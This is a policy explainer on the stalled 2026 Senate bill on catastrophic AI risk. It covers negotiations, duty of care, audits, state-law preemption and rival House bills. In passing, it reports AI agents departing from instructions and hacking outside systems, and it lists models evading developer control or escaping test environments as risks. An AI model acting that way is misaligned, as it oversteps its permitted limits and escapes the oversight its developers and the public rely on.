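# The Bipartisan AI Safety Bill in the US Senate, Autumn 2026

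## Which bill this was and how a bill moves through Congress

In early autumn 2026, US Senators John Thune (R-South Dakota), Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, meaning risks of mass death or very large damage. Their talks had stalled by September 29. According to an account dated to October, the bill then regained momentum because of warnings from inside the AI companies and voter anger that threatened Republicans in the November 3 midterm elections.

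There is good evidence for the stall but little for the October revival, as no report from that month describing fresh movement on the three senators' bill has come to light. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) is the closest match in wording, but it appeared on September 10, several weeks too early. It described lawmakers jolted by the warnings of a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Gold's sources thought the three senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and expected it to be introduced perhaps as early as the following week, but that did not happen. At the end of September, Cruz and Klobuchar both acknowledged a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The momentum therefore came before the stall, contrary to the October account.

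Later candidates fit less well. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) does describe alarmed executives and anxious voters, but its bill comes from three Democrats, including Mark Warner of Virginia. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), published on October 15, the consultant Evan Swarztrauber suggested that Democratic gains large enough to flip the Senate could push Republicans toward tougher AI bills. That was a forecast about the period after the vote, and Swarztrauber's examples were other bills. In late November, the Swedish news site Omni reported renewed will in both parties in *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a summary of a New York Times article, but it covers a range of proposals and singles out no bill.

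Even so, the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar text (the Senate draft, for short) is the likeliest subject of the October account. It was bipartisan, it was in the Senate, and it had recently stalled. On September 11 Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still rated it the likeliest vehicle for action that year. Two other bills deserve a look:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bipartisan AI testing bill dating from 2025, but its text was already public and what they lacked was a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
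- The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, was a House bill and did not depend on the three senators reaching a deal.

The October account was right about the political setting. On October 29, Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* a $4 million Democratic advertising campaign to test anxiety about AI in House races against Republican incumbents. But this pressure on members did not mean that a bill was moving. The Senate was away in October for the pre-election recess, and senators had left without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Staff could have kept trading drafts, but no committee or floor vote was expected until members returned.

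### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A law needs a more precise definition so that companies can tell whether it applies to them, and bills often set a threshold based on the computing power used to train the model. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much more restrictive bill from the progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Its House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A new government department would adjust the threshold every year.

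Developers can count operations, which makes the test easy to apply. The count is only a proxy for what a model can do, though, and as training methods improve, a model below the line can match an older one above it. Other measures are possible. The FRONTIER Act would scale its audits and assessments to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

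"Catastrophic risk" also needs a legal definition, which usually has to settle how large the harm must be and which causes count. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company showed to a few congressional offices in October, specified both. It would let the government seek to block a model over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

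Others listed different risks. MeriTalk reported that the framework from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington also included chemical threats and autonomous agents escaping from secure testing environments. Cruz wrote on X of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." Only biological danger appears in all three lists. Cruz's description omits loss of control, the fear behind much of the alarm that September.

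That omission may mean little, since a social media post is not a statutory definition and the senators had not released their text. They also had not settled the bill's core obligation. In mid-September they were still debating a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

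### The three senators and their posts

Thune was the Senate majority leader, who decides which bills reach the floor and when. Many bills die because they never get floor time, but this is less likely to happen to a bill that the majority leader helped write. Asked about the draft on September 15, Thune called it the "right approach" but would say only "we'll see" about whether it would gain support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso of Wyoming, the majority whip, who counts and gathers Republican votes, saw nothing close to ready for a vote.

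Cruz chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation. A committee chair decides which bills the committee takes up, so Cruz could give the draft its first formal hearing or leave it without one.

Klobuchar, a Democrat, made the draft bipartisan. It built on the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which she and Thune had introduced in November 2023. WLRN called the draft a "revived" AI safety bill in mid-September because the senators were reworking that earlier bill, not because the draft had recovered from its stall, which came later.

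Klobuchar could not speak for all Democrats, though. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had given feedback in the past but was not part of the September negotiations, Roll Call noted. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and opposed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, if the federal standard was too weak. A deal among the three sponsors would still have had to win Cantwell's support or advance despite Cantwell's objections.

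### From draft to law

A bill formally begins when a member introduces it, after which it gets a number and goes to a committee. For example, Sanders introduced the Senate version of the superintelligence ban on September 23. It became S. 5493 and went to the Commerce Committee, while Casar's House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

When the talks stalled, the Senate draft was not yet a numbered bill that a committee could vote on. AI companies and advocacy groups had seen a text and were sending comments to congressional staff.

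The next step is the markup, a meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Republicans had a majority on the Commerce Committee, so Cruz could in principle have advanced a bill on Republican votes alone, but he repeatedly cited the lack of agreement with Democrats. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he told Everett and Gold, adding that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

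Under Senate rules, it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills, and without those votes a minority can block a bill indefinitely. Neither party had 60 seats, so a bill that left committee with only one party's support would probably have gone no further. The bill's chances therefore depended heavily on the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar.

The threshold is high, but bills can meet it. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). After that vote, senators still had to consider amendments and vote on final passage.

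If no senator objects, the Senate can pass a measure more quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. Senators use this procedure for uncontroversial bills, and sometimes to force colleagues to object in public.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this shortcut on September 16 with a bill requiring AI systems to have a company-controlled "kill switch". Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy considered this the only feasible step in the near term and thought a fuller AI bill was impossible before the midterms, and probably after them too. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At least one senator was almost certain to object to the Senate draft, because companies, states and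 both parties were divided over what it should contain.

A bill that passes the Senate must also pass the House of Representatives in the same form. If the House changes it, the two chambers have to settle the differences and vote again. The House needs only a simple majority, but the Speaker controls which bills come to a vote. In September the Speaker was Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who wanted AI companies to regulate themselves and signaled that the House would take no action before its recess. A further complication was that House members who wanted a law already had their own bill, the FRONTIER Act.

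Finally, the president signs the bill or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Donald Trump publicly opposed new restrictions on AI companies, so the sponsors had to consider a possible veto as well as the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

Some measures skip part of this process because lawmakers attach them to a larger bill that Congress has to pass anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties tried in November to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense authorization bill. Crowell & Moring named those limits as the AI measure that Congress might act on by the end of the year.

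The Senate can still remove a provision after it has been added to a larger bill. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. No reporting from November shows the three senators trying to attach their draft to a larger bill.

### The calendar

Congress was short of time well before anyone spoke of a stall. On July 21 the Senate and House had 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball (2026), *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The House left after the week of September 14 and was not due back until after the election. The Senate began its last working week before the election on September 28, the day before Cruz and Klobuchar's standstill became public.

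That left the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and January 3 in which the outgoing Congress can still pass laws. Members who have lost their seats keep their votes until the end, and leaders often use the period to clear overdue business. Cruz saw it as the only time for a markup. In mid-September, Democrats expected to control at least one chamber from January and appeared ready to wait, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). If they expected to write the next bill themselves, they had less reason to accept a compromise on this one.

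Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends. Sponsors may reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. The 2023 bill from Thune and Klobuchar cleared committee but did not become law, so its sponsors had to start over. The Senate draft faces the same deadline because the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

This time the leadership will also change. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate, four short of 60. Thune will lose control of the floor schedule, and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship, which could pass to Cantwell. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader on December 1. By late November Cruz, too, was looking past the lame-duck session. He told reporters he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress," according to WFTV's *Senator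 proposes select committee on AI*.

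## What the Senate draft would require

No version of the Senate draft has become public since the talks stalled. Some companies and advocacy groups saw a text, but everyone else has to rely on the senators' remarks and on anonymous accounts of the talks from aides and lobbyists. Nearly all the detail comes from two Reuters articles, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, published on September 11, and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), published a few days later. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) lists the same provisions but takes them from the first Reuters article, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

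| Provision | Who described it | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on biological and nuclear threats | Cruz, in a post on X | On the record, but not a full list of risks |
| Testing of models with government experts | Klobuchar, in a statement | On the record as Klobuchar's aim, without detail |
| Duty of care for developers | Two Senate aides | Under debate, with "reasonable" undefined |
| Commerce secretary may ask for proof and send auditors | A Senate aide and a lobbyist | Under debate |
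| Government power to block unsafe models | A Senate aide and another person familiar with the talks | A goal of the negotiators, extent undecided |
| Role for federal courts when the government blocks a model | A Senate aide and a lobbyist | Structure undecided |
| Override of state laws on certain risks | Two Senate aides, later an aide and another lobbyist | Under debate, full list of risks unknown |

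A single aide may be the source for several of these rows, and Reuters noted that everything was still under negotiation. The items attributed to a named senator are the most reliable but also the vaguest.

### Risks and models in scope

*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes the bill Klobuchar was working on as targeting biological and nuclear threats, which Cruz also named on X. Reuters linked the pressure on Congress partly to reports of AI agents that had departed from their instructions and hacked outside systems. A law limited to biological and nuclear weapons would not cover such incidents.

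The full list of risks that states would no longer be free to regulate may be longer. An aide gave Reuters a few examples, including the design of nuclear or biological weapons, and Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models."

The draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. No report gives a threshold. The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer can calculate that number before training begins. If the Senate draft instead used a capability threshold, someone would have to test a model to determine whether the law's testing requirements applied to it, because capabilities become clear only through testing.

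### Testing with government experts

Klobuchar said the agreement would require developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models." A company could meet that requirement by running its own tests and reviewing the results with officials. A few days later, Reuters described a larger role for the government, in which the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test the products. Stan said the main disagreement was over who would control the tests.

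On September 16, a coalition of outside groups, ranging from Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Thune and Schumer, the two party leaders, to ask for mandatory, independent audits. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation posted (ARI, 2026), the groups argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

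Government auditors would meet the demand for independence if the government has enough of them. The Commerce Department has AI safety researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that a House discussion draft from June would have authorized $100 million a year for the center for three years. No account of the Senate draft mentions funding or specifies whether a company would have to wait for the test results before releasing a model. If not, the auditors might find a problem only after the public had access to the model.

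### How a duty of care works

Traffic law offers a comparison. A speed limit is a fixed rule that a driver either obeys or breaks. The duty to drive with reasonable care is broader, because a driver can breach it while under the limit, for example by going too fast on ice. Liability comes after a crash, when the injured person sues for compensation.

AI bills can use both fixed rules and duties of care. The June House draft contained a fixed rule that developers report safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Officials can check compliance by comparing two dates. But a fixed rule covers only what its drafters thought of, and AI methods change faster than Congress amends statutes. A duty of care can cover new methods without an amendment because it requires whatever precautions are reasonable for a given model. A model that can help design a virus calls for more care than one that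 writes advertising copy. However, a company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough to meet the duty.

Under ordinary American negligence law, courts enforce a duty of care mainly through lawsuits brought after someone has been harmed. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury. This works poorly for catastrophes, because a company facing claims for a million deaths would go bankrupt long before paying them all, and compensation cannot help the people who died. The Senate draft, as Reuters' sources described it, would work more like a safety inspection, letting the commerce secretary ask for proof of reasonable steps before anyone had been hurt.

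Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a separate discussion draft, would both require chatbot developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users and make developers and deployers legally responsible for harm their systems cause, according to MeriTalk. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) interprets the act as a move toward product liability, the body of law under which manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. No report on the three senators' draft mentions a new right for victims to sue or a penalty for developers who fail in their duty.

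The main difficulty is the word "reasonable," whose exact meaning Reuters could not determine. Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula, from a 1947 negligence case, requires a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The FRONTIER Act bases its audits on a similar comparison, in which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. For an AI-assisted pandemic, the loss would be enormous and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability, so two honest assessors could use the formula and reach opposite results.

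Someone therefore has to decide what the duty of care requires. If regulators judge a company by what its competitors do, the industry ends up defining its own duty. The signers of the September 16 letter objected to AI companies setting their own standards and wanted the government to set binding ones. A duty of care could satisfy them if the Commerce Department issued detailed requirements under it, but no report shows that the draft would give the department that power.

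The two Reuters accounts also leave the breadth of the duty unclear. In the first, companies would design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. In the second, they would take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a much broader category if the drafters meant it literally. The first account's headline mentions "known" major risks. If the draft limited the duty to known risks, a developer that did less testing might have fewer obligations because it would know of fewer risks.

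### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a company finishes training a model, and its biologists find that the model helps a person with modest laboratory training get much further with a dangerous pathogen than textbooks and a search engine would. The company adds filters to block requests for such help and plans to release the model publicly in a month.

The draft would very probably cover a model developed by Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. It is less clear whether it would cover a small firm's specialized biology model, which could be dangerous in that one field without being among the most advanced models overall. It is also less clear whether the draft would cover a model that a firm made by downloading and retraining another company's open model.

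The risk is biological, which is the only area that all the descriptions agree on. The draft would still need to define how much help is too much. The FRONTIER Act counts only assistance that is not otherwise publicly available, which would exclude a model that only repeats a textbook. No comparable test has been reported for the Senate draft.

The government might not learn what the company's biologists found. The commerce secretary could request proof of precautions but would first need a reason to ask, and no report mentions a duty on the company to disclose the findings. Mandatory testing before release would solve this problem.

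The company then sends as evidence its results with the filters on, records of attempts to get around them, and a plan to check the identity of biology users. The filters might stop 99 in 100 dangerous requests, but whether that would be enough depends on the missing definition. If the secretary doubts the evidence, auditors could test the model themselves, and they might defeat the filters in an afternoon.

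The negotiators were aiming to let the government block the release of models it deems unsafe, according to Reuters' sources. The accounts do not name the official who would use this power, though the commerce secretary is a plausible guess, given the secretary's other reported powers. It is also unclear whether "unsafe" would mean an immediate danger or merely a failure to prove reasonable care. The sources spoke only of blocking a release, so a company might still use the model internally, where an employee could misuse it or a thief could copy it.

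The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Much depends on what happens while the case is pending:

- Under Anthropic's draft bill the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government would therefore have to go to court first.
- Under the FRONTIER Act an emergency order would bind the developer as soon as it arrives. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the company ten days to request a hearing before the Commerce Department, and a later lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order.

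The Senate negotiators had not settled this structure. The company could lose its lead over competitors if its model were wrongly blocked for several months. A wrongful release could affect the public permanently, since a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies.

The draft would override state laws on such risks, so a state probably could not impose its own rules, such as requiring an audit before release.

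### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can explicitly override state law in a statute, and courts can also find that a federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both or when the state law obstructs the federal one. The dispute over AI is mostly about explicit overrides.

If a federal law sets a floor of one safety audit a year, California may still require two. It may not if the law sets a ceiling, even if its legislature thinks one audit is far too few. A ceiling does little damage to safety when the federal rule is strict and a lot when the rule is weak, so the argument over preemption is also about how strict the bill's other requirements should be.

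The Senate draft would reportedly stop states from enforcing their own laws on a limited set of risks. Neither Reuters account mentions an exception for stricter state laws, so the override resembles a ceiling on state regulation of those risks. The September 16 letter called instead for strong federal minimum standards that states could add to.

### The industry's case for one rulebook

Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, argues that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. At a December 1 panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. States could also define AI products differently. He thinks the cost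 would be hardest on smaller businesses, and that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

The CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it does not measure the savings from a narrow override like the one in the Senate draft.

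The count of state laws is better evidence for the industry's complaint. States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The CCIA has struggled to fight them one at a time. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Most of the friction Schruers described, however, comes from child safety and privacy rules, which an override for catastrophic risks would leave in place. The industry's strongest argument for the Senate draft is that a model is released in every state at once, so three states with different audit regimes would examine the same model for the same danger.

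### The states' case for keeping their laws

State lawmakers answer that they acted because Congress did not. Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told the December panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. His own bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" in a February letter, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

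A bipartisan group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress on June 16 to oppose the three-year freeze on state laws in the June House draft. The group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that tech companies would use the provision to challenge state measures in court, and that a freeze would keep legislators from responding as the technology advanced. A weak federal law could remain in force for years after its weaknesses became obvious.

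Fiefia would nevertheless leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. That division fits the Senate draft better than the June House draft, but it is somewhat at odds with HB 286, which itself dealt with frontier safety. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, suggested that Congress could instead match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. That would give companies something close to a common standard, set at the level of the strictest state rules.

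### From the moratorium to the June draft

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard. The 99-to-1 vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the moratorium once the effort to pass it had collapsed. Still, the vote was a heavy defeat for preemption without federal rules, and later proposals in Congress combined the two.

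The White House tried another route on December 11, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from certain funds in a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and the order itself did not repeal any.

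In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly displace conflicting state AI laws. EPIC denied that the agency had that power. But pressure can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

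Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. The sponsors cited the need for greater uniformity as one of their reasons, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Section 121 would have barred, for three years, state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would have left laws on the use or deployment of AI in place.

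The clause's term "development" is broad. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would override a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks, neither of which is mainly about catastrophic risk. The office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Roll Call found that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the new federal standards.

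Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But he judged it net-negative as written, because the new federal protections did not make up for its sweeping override of state laws.

### How Section 9(b) decides which laws survive

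The sponsors had narrowed the clause by the time they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) forbids states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, or reports of safety incidents. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the change had answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now backs the bill.

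Unlike the June freeze, Section 9 has no expiry date. States would lose control over fewer subjects than under the freeze, but they would not get it back automatically. Section 9 also has no delayed start, while the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write several of the main rules, so state duties could lapse before the federal ones were ready. At the December panel, Fiefia complained about a clause that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith attributed that clause to the FRONTIER bill, but it comes from the June draft.

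The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, in which case California's existing frontier law, SB 53, would survive. Or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, in which case SB 53 would lose its additional obligations. The clause bans *enforcing* such laws as well as adopting them, which supports the second reading. So does the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. But the summary is not part of the law, and a judge could conclude that Congress would have left out "new" if it had meant to cover existing laws.

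The clause would probably block only part of Utah's HB 286. The Utah bill's public safety plans and incident reports clearly fall within the forbidden areas, but its child protection plans would probably survive under the exception for minors. Its right for whistleblowers to sue would probably survive too, because it is not disclosure by a developer, an audit or an incident report.

A state could also require developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe without demanding disclosures, audits or reports. Section 9(b) does not obviously forbid such a law, but the Senate draft might. Reuters' sources said the draft would override state laws according to the risks they address, so a law governing a danger on the federal list would be overridden whatever form it took. The draft could therefore displace more state law on biological weapons than the House bill would. If the list left out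 loss of control, however, state laws on that subject might remain in force.

On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a new summary that turned Section 9(b) into a floor, so that federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. SB 53's survival would no longer depend on the meaning of "new," and a revived HB 286 could keep its safety plan requirements wherever they went beyond federal ones. The full text is not out, and its wording will again matter. Suppose a state requires incident reports within three days but counts only incidents that injure someone, while the federal law allows more time and also counts near misses. A court comparing one provision at a time might uphold the state's stricter deadline, while a court comparing the laws as a whole might strike it down. Developers would have to prepare for both outcomes until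 the question was settled.

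## How the talks stalled and what moved in October

The sponsors had planned to get a bill moving by early September. At a July 30 hearing, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after Congress's August recess, according to Whitford (2026) of the regulatory news service MLex.

Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that many Democrats preferred to legislate after the election, when they might claim more ownership of the result. Asked whether Congress could pass something on AI in 2026, Cantwell answered, "It's June." She added that "we were willing to talk" before President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that week. Cruz was also pursuing something larger. Duball noted that Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn met Trump on July 20 as Republicans tried to move a broad AI package that included a children's online safety bill.

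### From momentum to standstill

In September, the talks went from optimism to a standstill in 19 days. On September 10, while Congress was still away, Gold reported that sources saw the draft as the only viable option before 2027. "It's clear we need to act now and not wait," Klobuchar said in a statement. But Cantwell had posted her concerns about the effort on X on September 9. In a second article on September 11, Gold reported disagreements over how far the legislation should go and predicted "a rocky road ahead."

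The two articles conflict less than their headlines suggest. The first was mainly about how badly lawmakers wanted a bill after the Anthropic researcher's resignation, and the second was about what would be in it. The resignation could have made senators more eager to act without bringing their positions closer together. Their disagreements probably predated the September alarm, since the second headline used the word "reemerge."

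Gold's sources had thought the senators might introduce the bill in the week of September 14, the only week the House planned to meet before the election. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson replied that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, the country would "lose the race to China," and the House left on schedule.

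In the Senate, Thune sounded confident on Monday, September 14, when he told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead in AI, Reuters reported. A day later he was less sure that the bill would get "any traction," given "everything going on right now." Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, then added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch that Tuesday, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. That was a bad sign for a bill their own leader was helping to write. Thune either did not think it was ready to sell to colleagues or had more pressing business to raise with them.

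On Wednesday, September 16, Everett and Gold described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut." Kennedy tried that day to pass the kill switch bill, a modest proposal, by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it with a single objection, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first and worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

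The Senate draft would have addressed part of Paul's complaint, since it was to apply only to the most advanced models, but not his wish to study the subject before legislating.

By September 28, when senators returned for their last week before the election, expectations were very low. News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly act on before November was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. The next morning, Everett and Gold reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session and added, "I'm frustrated by that." It was also unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before November 3, although that is a much easier step than a markup.

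The talks had stalled, but nobody had walked out. Later on September 29, Cruz said on the Senate floor that he was still working on a catastrophic risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar. The stall therefore meant that the senators had no agreement and no date for a committee vote. Since they were still talking on the day the stall became public, further talks in October would not have been a revival on their own.

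### The AI Safety Board bill

Cruz made that remark while blocking another bill. Warner had asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which he sponsored with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange.

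The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, and companies building frontier models would have to:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

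Trump's June executive order had suggested that companies share their latest models with the government for a 30-day review before release. Warner's bill would have made the review compulsory and extended it to 45 days. But a board that found a serious problem during the review could presumably have delayed the release only if a standard already in force had been breached.

Warner called the request "as pared down as possible" and said that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Schatz argued that companies heading toward the largest stock market debuts in history could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill.

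The request needed unanimous consent, so one objection blocked it, and the objector did not have to give a reason. Warner's bill did not yet have a number or a committee's approval, so it could not pass that week without unanimous consent.

After the objection, the bill's sponsors could still use the ordinary legislative process, but a bill about the Commerce Department would probably go through the committee Cruz chaired. Kennedy's and Warner's requests appear to be the two blocked attempts that Lau and colleagues counted in September.

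Cruz said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws." He also presented AI development as an economic and ideological race with China and warned Congress against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner."

Cruz's complaint about the Commerce Department seems at odds with his own negotiations, which Reuters' sources had said might give the commerce secretary the power to demand proof of precautions and send in auditors. The two positions are compatible if Cruz would let the department inspect a model but wanted a court to make the final decision on blocking it. His warning about closed lawmaking is harder to reconcile with his own draft, which AI companies and advocacy groups had been commenting on for weeks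 while the public had not seen it.

Warner can hardly have expected all 100 senators to agree, but his request made Cruz explain himself in public. In doing so, Cruz stated his terms more specifically than at any other time that month.

### What the senators disagreed about

Neither Cruz nor Klobuchar published a list of the points that divided them, so their positions have to be inferred from brief statements. Some of Cruz's clearest remarks were about Warner's bill, so they are indirect evidence about the talks with Klobuchar.

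Cruz's public description of the bill covered fewer risks than Klobuchar's. Gold reported a disagreement over how far to go, which is consistent with this difference but also with several others. A Democrat would have struggled to present a weapons-only bill as an answer to a month of news about AI agents breaking into outside systems.

The government's power to block a model was also unsettled, according to Reuters. Cruz's preference for judges suggests that he was the one resisting a stronger agency, but there is no direct source for this. Cantwell, by contrast, said in a floor speech on September 15 that industry should not be able to do what it wants, and called for strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards."

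State laws were another issue. Cruz said federal standards must address them, and Cantwell opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak. Klobuchar's view is the least documented, but the draft she was negotiating contained a limited override, so she was at least willing to bargain over one.

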